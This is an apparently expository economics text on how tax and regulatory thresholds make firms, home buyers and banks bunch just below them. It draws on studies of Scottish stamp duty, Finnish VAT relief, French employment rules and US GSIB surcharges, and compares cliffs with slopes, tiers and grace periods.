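The UK's new schedule applied in Scotland for four months, until the Scottish Government replaced it with its own Land and Buildings Transaction Tax on 1 April 2015. This tax also had kinks instead of notches, but it charged more on expensive homes. Borbely (2021), in *Limiting the distortionary effects of transaction taxes*, studied both changes using the records of 716,275 home sales between April 2012 and December 2017.

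The Scottish Government announced its final rates in January 2015, and they took effect on 1 April. For homes above about £333,000, the new tax was higher than the UK tax it replaced, so buyers could save money by completing before that date. Borbely calls such a date a *time notch* because the tax on a given home jumps from one day to the next.

Borbely used the seasonal pattern and the year-to-year trend to estimate how many sales there would have been each month without the announcement. In March 2015, about three times as many homes above £333,000 were sold as expected, a surplus of 1,104 sales. The average saving was about £9,010. Over the next three months, sales fell only 423 short of the estimate. The deadline may have prompted some purchases that would not otherwise have happened, or buyers may have brought purchases forward from much later in the year.

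Buyers of cheaper homes had a reason to wait for the new rates. In February and March, sales of homes between £145,000 and £333,000 were 16% to 17% below the expected level, although waiting saved only about £397 on average. Sales did not jump in April but spiked in the summer, perhaps because buyers who had waited were only then completing their purchases.

Holding the total number of sales constant, Borbely estimates that these changes in timing cost £7.05 million in tax. By the same kind of calculation, the pricing of homes below the old notches had cost £9.49 million a year. The rush therefore cost less than another year of the notches would have. The UK government avoided most of this cost by acting overnight. That is easier when a reform only changes how much people pay than when they have to prepare for new duties.

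### Scottish prices before and after

Like Kleven and Waseem, Borbely measured bunching with a fitted curve, and allowed for the popularity of prices that are multiples of £10,000, £25,000 and £50,000. The table shows excess sales near each threshold as a multiple of the number expected in an average £5,000 price band there. The results for the new schedule start in June 2015, after the worst of the rush and its aftermath.

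| Threshold | Schedule | Change at the threshold | Excess bunching |
|---|---|---|---|
| £125,000 | Old | Tax jumps by £1,250 | 0.54 |
| £250,000 | Old | Tax jumps by £5,000 | 1.88 |
| £500,000 | Old | Tax jumps by £5,000 | 2.59 |
| £1 million | Old | Tax jumps by £10,000 | 3.40 |
| £145,000 | New | Marginal rate rises from 0% to 2% | None found |
| £250,000 | New | Marginal rate rises from 2% to 5% | 0.27 |
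| £325,000 | New | Marginal rate rises from 5% to 10% | None found |
| £750,000 | New | Marginal rate rises from 10% to 12% | 1.27 |

Under the old schedule, there were also fewer sales than expected at prices up to £15,000 to £20,000 above each notch, so some sellers had evidently cut their prices by several times the tax at stake. Borbely adopts Best and Kleven's explanation that many buyers are short of cash and can borrow most of the price but must pay the tax upfront. An extra £5,000 of tax therefore matters more to them than an extra £5,000 on the price.

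Over the 32 months of data under the old schedule, bunching reduced tax revenue by £32.77 million, or 22.4% of what homes in the affected price ranges would otherwise have yielded. Lower prices alone account for £26.1 million of this loss, and part of it was tax on sales that did not happen.

The fairest comparison is at £250,000, the only price that was a threshold under both schedules. Bunching there fell by 86%, and a preference for round prices can't explain the fall because the price was equally round before and after the reform. Borbely also found nothing unusual at £500,000 or £1 million once they had stopped being thresholds. This agrees with the earlier evidence from Pakistan, where the spikes disappeared once the notches were gone.

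The bunching that remained does not fit Saez's formula well. If all buyers were equally sensitive, bunching should have been greatest at £325,000, where the marginal rate rose by five percentage points. Borbely found none there and the most at £750,000, where the rate rose by only two points. Borbely suggests that people aim for thresholds that are also memorable round numbers. A kink at £743,000 might have attracted less attention. Some buyers may also have believed that the higher rate still applied to the whole price, as it had until 2014.

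So many Scottish homes sell at round prices that Borbely had to use price bands £5,000 wide, which would hide small responses such as a seller cutting the price by a few hundred pounds to get below a kink.

The change in rates is a bigger obstacle to measuring how the slope affected the number of sales. Between £125,000 and £380,000, where the Scottish tax was lower than the old stamp duty, Borbely found that sales rose by 17% to 29% relative to cheaper homes, whose tax had not changed. Above £380,000, where the tax was higher, there was little overall effect, though sales of some of the most expensive homes fell. The reform changed both the amount of tax people paid and the shape of the schedule, so these results reflect both.

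Stamp duty also suited a slope because buyers on both sides of each threshold had to file a return, so staying below it let them avoid only the tax. In Finland, where crossing the value added tax threshold also meant filing returns, replacing the notch with a slope did not reduce bunching.

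## Why a slope can fail: the fixed cost of entering a regime

Value added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that firms collect from their customers and pay to the state, minus the VAT they paid on their own purchases. From 1995 to 2015, Finnish firms with annual sales below about €8,500 did not have to charge it or file VAT returns. In *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*, Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016) used Finnish business tax records from 2000 to 2013 to find out why so many firms stayed just below this threshold. About 90% of the firms near it had a single owner, and most had no employees.

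### Finland's tax notch becomes a kink

Until 2004, a firm that crossed the threshold owed VAT on all its sales, including the first €8,500. At the standard rate of 22%, crossing it added €1,870 to the tax bill of a firm with no purchases to deduct. Unless the firm could raise its prices, it had to sell about €10,900 a year to keep as much money as it did at €8,500.

In 2004, Finland replaced the notch with a kink by letting firms above the threshold claim back part of their VAT. The share they had to pay rose linearly with sales, from zero at €8,500 to the full amount at €20,000 (€22,500 from 2005). For a firm with sales of €10,000 and no deductible costs, the tax fell from €2,200 to roughly €250.

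From 2005, a firm with sales of S and no deductible costs paid:

0.22 × S × (S − 8,500)/14,000

As the firm's sales grew, both its bill and the share of the bill it had to pay increased. The marginal rate therefore rose from 13% just above the threshold to 57% at the end of the phase-in range, well above the ordinary 22%.

If the tax had been keeping firms small, bunching should have fallen sharply after 2004. Harju and colleagues measured the excess of firms below the threshold as a multiple of the number expected in one €100 band of sales. It was 3.63 before the relief and 3.42 after it, a statistically insignificant difference. They calculate that it should have dropped to about 0.9 if firms' sensitivity to tax had stayed the same. Bunching also did not decline gradually over the next few years, as it might have if owners had needed time to learn about the relief.

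### Simpler returns in 2010

A firm that crossed the threshold also had to file VAT returns every month, show the tax separately on its receipts and invoices, and learn which rates applied to what it sold. In 2010, Finland let firms with sales below €25,000 file once a year. It also let them claim the relief by ticking a box on the ordinary return instead of filing a separate form. This time bunching fell by 1.35, or 39%.

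| Years | Tax at the threshold | Paperwork above the threshold | Excess bunching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Notch | Monthly returns | 3.63 |
| 2004–2009 | Kink | Monthly returns, separate form for the relief | 3.42 |
| 2010–2013 | Kink | Annual return, box to tick for the relief | 2.08 |

Firms often stayed just below the VAT threshold for years. Almost a quarter of those in the €1,000 band just below it were still there a year later, compared with about a tenth in nearby bands. Between 2005 and 2013, Finnish firms just below the threshold in labour-intensive trades did not grow on average, while similar firms in Sweden, which had no VAT threshold, increased their sales by 10% to 15% a year. Harju and colleagues found little sign that owners were splitting their firms or under-reporting sales, though tax records do not show undeclared cash sales.

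One estimate of the cost of complying with VAT is about €1,600 a year, or 19% of sales at the threshold. It is based on how much income the most responsive firms gave up to stay below the line, and it assumes that paperwork caused all of the bunching there. Survey estimates are usually €600 to €800. The higher figure includes the effort of understanding the rules, which surveys may miss, but it is probably too high because it ignores the value of the working hours that owners saved by selling less.

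### Did owners know about the relief?

Only about 30% of firms just above the threshold claimed the relief in 2004 and 2007. Owners who didn't know about it would still have thought they faced a notch, which could explain why bunching hardly changed. After 2010, the share rose to about 60%, so some of the fall in bunching may have been a delayed response to the lower tax.

Harju and colleagues have other evidence that tax mattered little. Between 2007 and 2011, Finland cut the VAT rate for hairdressers from 22% to 8% but left the rate for beauty salons unchanged. Between 2004–2006 and 2007–2009, excess bunching fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 7.25 to 6.10 among hairdressers and from 6.11 to 4.83 among beauty salons, so the rate cut had no visible effect. This is a weak test, though, because the relief meant that the cut only lowered the marginal rate just above the threshold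 from about 13% to 5%, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a fall of about 2 in hairdressers' bunching.

Firms below the threshold could register for VAT voluntarily, for example to reclaim the tax on their purchases. Those that did were already filing returns, so crossing the threshold changed only their tax. Harju and colleagues found no significant bunching among them. This is what one would expect if paperwork was the main obstacle, although firms that choose to register may also be more ambitious than others.

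Filing more often did not seem to deter firms already in the system. From 2010, firms had to file quarterly once their sales passed €25,000 and monthly once they passed €50,000, but they did not bunch at either threshold more than the usual preference for round numbers would explain. Together, these results suggest that the entry cost was the main reason firms stayed small, though how much of the effect it explains is uncertain because few firms took up the relief. The published version of the study, *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen, 2019), reaches the same conclusion.

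### Finland gives up the slope

Finland ended the relief on 1 January 2025 because the EU had abolished graduated VAT relief for small firms. The official reason, given in *Council Directive (EU) 2020/285* (2020), is that such relief is complicated and "contributes little to reducing the compliance burden of small enterprises".

The relief was troublesome to run. In a Finnish Parliament document, critics of an earlier plan to extend it complained that it was hard to understand and that officials had to correct the resulting errors by hand. The tax authority estimated that raising the threshold to €20,000 and dropping the relief would save about 30 person-years of work.

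The relief was also widely used, with 80,000 companies applying for it in 2023, according to *SY disappointed VAT threshold not rising* (2024), a news item from the Finnish small business association Suomen Yrittäjät. Eeva Kalli, a Centre Party MP, told the Finnish Parliament that the relief had been a good innovation because it lowered the barrier to growth, and that ending it was a substantial tax rise for small firms. The bunching data give little support to her claim about growth.

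In its place, Finland raised the threshold from €15,000 to €20,000. According to the Finnish Tax Administration's *VAT rules for small business will change*, a firm now owes VAT only from the day it crosses the threshold, not for the whole accounting period as before. This removes the jump in the year of crossing. But a firm is exempt only if its sales in the previous year were also below the threshold, so the notch returns the following year, when the firm owes VAT from its first sale.

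The EU did less about the entry cost. In its *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 2006/112/EC* (2018), the European Commission noted that firms lost access to simpler VAT rules when they outgrew the exemption, which gave them another reason to stay small. It proposed simpler registration and record-keeping, and less frequent returns, for all firms with sales of up to €2 million. The final directive guarantees simpler reporting only to exempt firms.

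### The notch that remains

In the firm model, a notch of 8 made every firm up to 4 units above the line shrink to it, for a total loss of 10.67. Suppose half of that notch is an entry cost and lawmakers can phase in only the other half. The remaining notch of 4 would, on its own, still make firms up to √(2 × 4), or 2.83, units above the line shrink to it, for a loss of 3.77, about 35% of the original.

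The loss is larger once the phased-in half is included. A firm that crosses the line pays the entry cost and then a rising charge as well, so a few more firms prefer to stop at the line. If E is the entry cost and G is the scalable part, spread over a phase-in range of width W, the bunching range is:

√(2E/k) + G/(kW)

The table shows the result for different entry costs when the whole burden is 8, k is 1 and W is 16.

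| Entry cost (E) | Scalable part (G) | Firms at the line | Total loss | Share of the full notch's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 19% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.38 | 3.20 | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.08 | 5.27 | 49% |
| 6 | 2 | 3.59 | 7.80 | 73% |
| 8 | 0 | 4.00 | 10.67 | 100% |

Phasing in half of the burden removes half of the loss but less than a quarter of the bunching.

This explains only part of what happened in Finland. If the tax jump was about €1,870 and the entry cost €1,600, the model predicts that the relief would reduce bunching by about a quarter, but bunching fell by 6%. Either owners counted the paperwork as a cost of more than €1,600, or many of them did not take the relief into account.

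A relief can also add to the entry cost. Finnish firms had to learn how the scheme worked and, until 2010, fill in an extra form to benefit from it. By contrast, Scotland's property tax reform didn't require buyers to apply for anything new.

### Closer monitoring in Spain

Spanish tax officials monitor firms above a certain size more strictly. Harju and colleagues report that Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2016) found firms bunching just below this threshold, but not at a kink in the corporate tax rate. The pattern is the same as in Finland, although the Spanish firms are much larger.

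However, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute the bunching to evasion, so the firms seem to have been avoiding scrutiny more than paperwork. The cost of scrutiny depends on how much a firm has to hide, and simpler forms would not reduce it. But monitoring can be increased gradually. A tax authority could audit 2% of firms just below the line, 4% of those just above it and a rising share of larger firms, which would remove much of the notch without changing the filing rules.

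### Major polluters in the United States

Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory becomes a "major source" when its potential emissions of a pollutant reach a threshold, usually 100 tons a year. The threshold is 25 tons in areas with extremely poor air quality, and 10 in one Californian district. Engineers estimate potential emissions from the factory's design, its pollution controls and any legal limit on its operating hours. Major sources face tighter standards, more frequent permit renewals and more enforcement. In areas that fail air quality standards, they must also buy offsets, which pay for pollution cuts elsewhere.

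For *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) collected permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine states and found substantial bunching below the thresholds. In their model, major sources face both a fixed cost and a higher price for each ton they emit. Their preliminary estimates imply that being a major source is worthwhile only for plants with potential emissions of at least about 124 tons, so plants that would otherwise fall between 100 and 124 tons cut back to the 100-ton threshold.

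They have not yet published a dollar estimate of the fixed cost, so it is unclear how much of the bunching would remain if the other burdens rose gradually. Not all of the bunching is wasteful. A plant that gets below 100 tons by fitting better filters is doing what the law intends, while one that agrees to run fewer hours is giving up output.

### Which duties can grow with size

The table splits some common regulatory duties into a fixed part and a scalable part.

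| Duty | Mostly an entry cost | Can grow with size |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whether the rule applies | Reading the rule, taking legal advice | Very little |
| Registration | Completing the form, naming a contact | The fee |
| Record-keeping | Choosing and setting up a system | The number of records |
| Written safety policy | Drafting and approving it | The number of activities it covers |
| Regular reports | Learning the form | How often they are due, and in how much detail |
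| Outside audit | Finding an auditor and explaining the business | Audit hours, sample size |
| Testing | Equipment and trained staff | The number of tests |
| Levy or insurance | Arranging payment | The amount |

A firm incurs the fixed costs first, because it has to understand a rule and set up its records before it can send an auditor even a small sample. These costs are also easy to overlook. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic note in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that learning the regulations and building relationships with regulators can be substantial barriers, but their measure of compliance costs does not capture these separately.

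### Making entry cheaper

In the model, cutting the entry cost by 10% reduces the loss from the remaining notch by about 15%, and halving the entry cost reduces the loss by 65%.

Reducing the burden of filing is the method with the best evidence, which comes from Finland's 2010 reform. Harju proposed going further by having the tax authority grant the relief automatically, so that firms would not have to apply for it. The proposal appears in *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a press release from VATT, the Helsinki institute where the three economists worked. Harju and colleagues also suggest merging the VAT forms with the annual income tax return, which small firms have to file anyway.

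Shared templates work in a similar way. If a regulator or trade association writes a model safety policy, each firm pays only to adapt it. This saves the most when firms face similar risks. When their risks differ, a firm may adopt a policy that has little to do with its own.

Lawmakers can also raise the threshold to a level where the entry cost matters less. A cost of €1,600 is a heavy burden for a firm with sales of €8,500 but trivial for one with sales of €8.5 million. Harju and colleagues use a formula by Keen and Mintz to estimate the best VAT threshold for Finland, comparing the cost of including one more firm with the value of the tax it would pay. The firm spends €1,600 on compliance and the state spends €320 on administration. They value each euro of public money at €1.30, so the state's spending counts as €416 and the total cost is €2,016. Each euro of sales yields about 17 cents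 of VAT, and the net benefit is 30% of that, or about 5 cents. The benefit equals the cost at sales of about €40,000. This estimate depends heavily on the entry cost. If compliance cost €700, as surveys suggest, and administration fell in proportion, the best threshold would be about €17,500.

Regulators could also ask every firm, even those below the line, to complete a light registration. Firms that later cross the line would then have done part of the work already. But this can be expensive if it shifts the cost of entry without reducing it. Suppose that in the model registration costs 0.5, out of a total entry cost of 4. Requiring it of every firm cuts the loss from the notch from 3.77 to 3.09, which saves less than it costs to register two small firms. Universal registration therefore makes sense only if it is very cheap or the regulator needs the information for other reasons.

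Voluntary registration avoids most of this problem because firms that gain nothing from it can stay out. After Finland simplified its returns in 2010, the share of firms below the threshold that were registered voluntarily rose from 45% to 55%. Since registered firms did not bunch, this increase may account for about half of the subsequent fall in bunching.

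## Splitting one line into several tiers

Lawmakers who cannot phase in a duty continuously can still split one cliff into several smaller ones. Suppose that, in the firm model, they divide the crossing cost F into n equal steps, so that a firm pays F/n at each line it crosses. The bunching range at the single cliff was w = √(2F/k), so the range at each step is √(2F/(nk)), which equals w/√n.

With n steps, n × w/√n firms shrink, which is √n times as many as at the single cliff. Each step causes a loss of k(w/√n)³/6, so the total loss is the original loss, kw³/6, divided by √n. The table shows the results for F = 8 and k = 1.

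| Tiers above the exemption (n) | Size of each step | Bunching range of each step | Firms that shrink | Largest loss for one firm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 4 | 7.54 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 1 | 3.77 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 0.5 | 2.67 |

Compared with a single step, four steps of 2 make twice as many firms shrink but halve the total loss. Halving the loss again takes sixteen steps, so the first few splits reduce it the most.

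The lines must be at least w/√n apart. If they are closer, some firms just above one line will drop past it to the line below, and the total loss will be higher than the table shows. Four steps of 2 need 2 units between neighbouring lines, so they cover about 8 units of size. A slope over the same 8 units would have a loss of 3.92, so four tiers achieve about four fifths of the slope's saving. As with the slope, some of the saving comes from a lighter burden. Firms with ideal sizes up to 8 units above the first line bear a total of 24 under the four steps and 32 under the single cliff.

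Uneven steps leave much of the original loss, because the loss at each step grows with the step's size raised to the power 1.5. If the four steps are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the total loss is 6.68, and the first step causes 79% of it. Two steps of 7 and 1 leave 86% of the original loss. Entry costs tend to make the first step the largest, as they did for Finnish firms that had to start filing VAT returns. The number of tiers in a law, whether it covers banks or AI developers, is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the incentive to stay small.

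### A score for the largest American banks

American banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system must hold extra capital, the funding from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses. The Federal Reserve classes eight of them as global systemically important banks, or GSIBs. The extra capital they must hold, called a surcharge, is a percentage of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

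The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the surcharge, describes the present system. Each bank first calculates a score by an international method known as method 1, which covers five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace the bank's services, complexity, and cross-border business. For each indicator within these categories, the bank divides its own figure by the total for the world's largest banks. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200 points, and a bank becomes a GSIB at 130 points.

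It must then calculate a second score using method 2, which drops the category for services that are hard to replace and adds one for reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can dry up in a crisis. Method 2 also multiplies most of the bank's dollar figures by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with a world total. The bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges, which is currently the one from method 2 for all eight banks.

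Under method 2, a score of 130 to 229 means a surcharge of 1.0%, and each further band of 100 points adds half a percentage point. The higher rate applies to all of the bank's risk-weighted assets, so each threshold is a proportional notch like those in the old stamp duty. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion of capital when its score rises from 329 to 330.

The bank can still invest that $5 billion, so the cost is the difference between what shareholders expect to earn and what lenders would have charged. If that gap were 5 percentage points, the step would cost the bank $250 million a year.

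### From half-point steps to tenth-point steps

The Fed chose wide bands in 2015 so that a modest change in a bank's business would usually not change its surcharge. It has since found that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at the end of the year. In March 2026, it proposed bands of 20 points, each adding a tenth of a percentage point to the surcharge. The table shows the capital that a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need at the same score under each design.

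| Method 2 score | Present surcharge | Capital needed | Proposed surcharge | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0% | $10 billion | 1.2% | $12 billion |
| 230 | 1.5% | $15 billion | 1.3% | $13 billion |
| 280 | 1.5% | $15 billion | 1.5% | $15 billion |
| 329 | 1.5% | $15 billion | 1.7% | $17 billion |
| 330 | 2.0% | $20 billion | 1.8% | $18 billion |

The step at each line would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. Banks just below an old line would need more capital than now, banks just above it would need less, and banks in the middle of an old band would see no change. The Fed estimates that the narrower bands would not change the average surcharge.

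In the firm model, splitting each step into five cuts the loss to 1/√5, or 45%, of its former level. This holds for the banks only if none of them would now lower its score by more than about 45 points to get below a line. Otherwise, the new lines would be too close together for the formula to apply.

The proposal would leave the largest step unchanged. A bank that reaches 130 points under method 1 would still go from no surcharge to 1.0%, a step ten times the size of the new ones. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $10 billion. The bank would also become subject to the strictest category of capital standards and a separate rule on how much long-term debt it must issue to absorb losses. Suppose a 2.0% surcharge consists of the entry step plus either two steps of 0.5 percentage points or ten of 0.1. If banks were evenly spread across the scores, the model's total loss would be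 only 23% lower with the smaller steps.

The method 1 bands would also stay as they are, because the Fed wants them to match the international standard. Their surcharges rise in half-point steps up to 2.5%, then by a full point at a score of 530. Other parts of the proposal would reduce method 2 scores enough that method 1 would set the surcharge for two of the eight banks, which would still face half-point steps.

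### Dressing up for 31 December

Most of the figures behind the score come from a single day, 31 December, so a bank can reduce them in December and build them up again in January, a practice known as window dressing. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts, such as interest rate swaps, that banks arrange directly with each other and with customers. They are well suited to window dressing because their indicator counts the contracts' face value, and banks can cancel offsetting contracts without much changing their risks.

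Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), three Federal Reserve economists, compared the indicators across quarters in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* At the largest US banks, the face value of these derivatives fell by a statistically significant 13.4% in the fourth quarter. Total exposures, the measure of size, fell by 0.8%, which was not significant.

A fall in December could have other causes, such as customers closing positions before the holidays. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tried to separate these from the effect of the surcharge. The underlying working paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period so that influences common to both cancel out. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end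 fall in derivatives to the surcharge rules, and that half amounts to 3% to 5% of global activity in these contracts each year.

Banks in the European Union seem to do the same. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found that GSIBs there shrink their balance sheets at year-end enough to lower their surcharges or avoid the classification. They do so partly by cutting what they lend to and borrow from other financial firms.

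The Financial Services Forum, the American banks' trade group, disputes the evidence for the United States. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, its study of US data from 2018 to 2023, found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing by its members. That is a high standard to meet with only 48 year-end observations, six for each of eight banks. The Forum also suggests that wider economic forces may affect large and small banks alike, but a difference-in-differences study is designed to remove such shared effects. The international evidence therefore seems more persuasive, though it does not show how much each American bank adjusts.

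Narrower bands would not reduce the average profit from window dressing. Suppose a bank can take 7 points off its score for one day, and its starting score is equally likely to be anywhere in a band. With 100-point bands, it has a 7% chance of getting below a line and saving $5 billion of capital. With 20-point bands, it has a 35% chance of saving $1 billion. The average saving is $350 million in both cases. Narrower bands shrink the saving for a bank just above a line, but they also put many more banks close enough to a line to save something.

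Under the Fed's proposed change in measurement, GSIBs would report derivatives, traded securities, and their claims on and debts to other financial firms as averages of daily values, and the score would use the average for the whole year. A bank that reduced its derivatives by 13.4% for the last ten business days of December would lower its annual average by only about 0.5%. The Fed estimates that averaging would raise method 2 scores by about 2%, mostly because of derivatives.

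An earlier version, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2023), would have required daily averages for nearly all of these figures. The 2026 proposal that replaces it would allow monthly averages for assets that are hard to value or hard to adjust for a single day, partly to reduce banks' reporting costs.

Banks below the entry line would face a looser test, based on the average of four quarter-end figures. A bank just over 130 points could therefore still get below the line by shrinking its balance sheet on four days a year. The Fed argues that these banks have less reason to manage their figures and less capacity to report them daily. This is probably true of most of them, but a bank close to 130 points has more at stake than any GSIB near a tenth-point line.

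### Many small changes or a few large ones

Some of the affected banks disliked narrow bands. When the Fed first proposed them in 2023, senior bankers complained of "death by one thousand cuts", according to *Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. Almost any growth will change a bank's surcharge under narrow bands, whereas a bank in the middle of a wide band can plan for years around the same one.

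The bankers are right that the surcharge would change more often under the new bands. If a bank's score starts at a random position within its band and rises by 15 points in a year, the bank has a 15% chance of moving up a band under the old 100-point bands and a 75% chance under the new 20-point ones. But the average increase in the surcharge is 0.075 percentage points in both cases. Under the new bands, the bank will probably face an increase of 0.1 percentage points, whereas under the old ones it will probably face none but could face 0.5. Measured by variance, the surcharge is less volatile under the new bands.

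The Fed gives a similar reply in its 2026 proposal, saying that smaller changes at each line would make it easier for banks to plan their capital. Banks also have time to prepare for an increase. A lower surcharge applies from the following January, but a higher one applies a year after that, and only if the next year's score confirms it. For example, if a bank with a 2.0% surcharge has a score at the end of 2026 that implies 2.2%, the increase is due in January 2029. But if its score at the end of 2027 implies 2.1%, the bank will need only 2.1%.

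The rules already include this delay, but because the surcharge is in effect the lower of the last two results, a bank that temporarily lowers its figures every other year can keep its surcharge down permanently. Basing the surcharge on annual averages would make this much harder, since the bank would have to be smaller for most of the year.

### Lines that stand still while the economy grows

Banks can also move into higher tiers without becoming more important to the financial system. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' total method 2 score rose by 18%, while their method 1 score fell by 3%. Method 2 uses fixed multipliers for dollar amounts, so inflation and economic growth push its scores up. Method 1 mostly avoids this because it compares each bank with the others.

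The Fed's proposal would divide most of the method 2 multipliers by 1.2 and then adjust all of them each year for growth in the US economy, measured in current dollars. This has the same effect as moving every threshold at once, and is simpler than revising dozens of them one by one. The proposal would also reduce the weight of short-term borrowing in the score from about 30% to 20%.

Together, the changes would reduce the average surcharge by 0.4 percentage points and the total by $23 billion, or 10%. The Fed acknowledges that this could make the banks less able to withstand a shock. The Forum wants a larger correction. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue on its behalf in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the proposal only partly makes up for past growth.

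The large banks also disagree among themselves about the score. Method 2 now measures short-term borrowing relative to risk-weighted assets, but the proposal would count the dollar amount instead, which would help banks with few risk-weighted assets. Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns about it.

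As of early December 2026, the rule was not final. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the wider package of capital rules by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) adds that her testimony covered the surcharge. A day later, Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, wrote that the reforms could still narrow the gap between American and international surcharges. If the Fed adopts the proposal, it will take effect two quarters later, so evidence on whether banks stop clustering below the lines is some years away.

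### Small steps for inefficient cars

The US Gas Guzzler Tax has had narrow tiers for much longer. It applies to new cars rated below about 22.5 miles per gallon, with a threshold halfway between each whole number and the next. Slemrod puts the average step at about $800 per car and the largest at $1,300.

Since the lines are one mile per gallon apart, the tax rises by an average of about $800 for each mile per gallon lost. If this equals the harm done by the extra petrol, a smooth tax that fell by $80 for each tenth of a mile per gallon gained would give every carmaker the right incentive.

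The stepped tax gives almost no carmaker that incentive. The table shows what a carmaker saves by making a car just efficient enough to reach the next line.

| Shortfall from the next line (miles per gallon) | Tax saved per car | Value of the fuel saving | Saving per mile per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $800 | $80 | $8,000 |
| 0.2 | $800 | $160 | $4,000 |
| 0.5 | $800 | $400 | $1,600 |
| 1.0 | $800 | $800 | $800 |

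A company whose car is a tenth of a mile per gallon short of the line would spend up to $800 per car on an improvement worth $80. Once the car reaches the line, the company gains nothing from the next nine tenths of a mile per gallon. In a 2012 study of the tax, Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers adjusted their cars' ratings to finish just on the lower-tax side of a line.

An $800 step is small compared with the price of a high-performance car, but so is the cost of gaining a tenth of a mile per gallon, perhaps with different tyres or a change to the gearing. In the firm model, this means a low k, which widens the bunching range at every step. The steps therefore need to be smaller when the trigger measure is cheaper to adjust. Even a small step may be worth avoiding when the measure is a car's fuel rating or a bank's derivatives on one day in December.

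## Phasing duties in over time

A lawmaker can also leave a threshold where it is and delay the duties it triggers. Under a *grace period*, the new duties begin a set time after a firm crosses the threshold. Under a *multi-year test*, they apply only once a firm has been above the threshold for several years. A lawmaker can also introduce duties one by one, for example by requiring a firm to register immediately but not to get an outside audit until its third year.

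These delays start when each firm crosses the threshold, so they do not set off a rush like the one before Scotland's property tax change, when all buyers faced the same deadline.

### What a delay is worth

A firm would rather pay later than now because it can use the money in the meantime. If it can earn 10% a year, €100 due in five years is worth €100 ÷ 1.1⁵, or about €62, today. A five-year delay therefore cuts the cost of a permanent duty by about 38%.

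The table applies this to a set of duties that cost €10,000 a year forever. Without a delay, the present value of that cost is €100,000 at the moment of crossing the threshold.

| When the duties begin | Cost at the moment of crossing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| At once | €100,000 | None |
| After a one-year grace period | €90,900 | 9% |
| After a five-year grace period | €62,100 | 38% |
| After five consecutive years above the line, if the firm never dips | €62,100 | 38% |
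| After five consecutive years above the line, if the firm dips in its fourth year | €42,400 | 58% |
| A third at once, a third after one year, a third after five years | €84,300 | 16% |
| A fifth after each of the first five years | €75,800 | 24% |

A one-year grace period gives a firm time to prepare but barely changes its incentive to stay small. A five-year delay cuts the present value of the duty's cost by 22% at a discount rate of 5% and by 60% at a rate of 20%, so it is worth most to young firms that find it hard to borrow.

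A grace period delays the notch without making it smaller. Suppose that in the firm model the crossing cost of 8 and the profit a firm gives up by shrinking are both yearly amounts. With a five-year grace period, all firms grow to their ideal size until the duties begin. Firms up to 4 units above the line then do better by shrinking back to it. The total loss is 38% lower, but the same firms end up at the line.

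This assumes that firms can change size freely. In practice, shrinking means dismissing people and turning away customers, so some firms that have grown will stay above the line and take on the duties. A grace period probably reduces bunching mainly because firms are reluctant to shrink.

### Forty-nine employees

French firms take on several duties when they reach 50 employees. In the 1990s, they had to set up a works council that met at least every other month, give it office space and fund it with 0.2% of payroll. They also needed a health and safety committee, paid a training levy of 1.5% of payroll instead of 0.9%, and had to follow a special legal process to lay off more than nine people.

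Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, pooled French data from 1994 to 2000 and counted 9,916 firms with 49 employees but only 4,140 with 50. About 34% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 17% of firms with 40 employees.

Gourio and Roys asked whether the burden was mainly a yearly cost or a one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up the committees. In their model, a yearly cost alone leaves no firms with between 50 and 55 employees, because they would all do better at 49. A one-off cost leaves some, because a firm that has already paid it has no reason to avoid 50. They found evidence of a large one-off cost. There were 2.40 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50, but only 1.47 times as many among firms that had once had more than 55.

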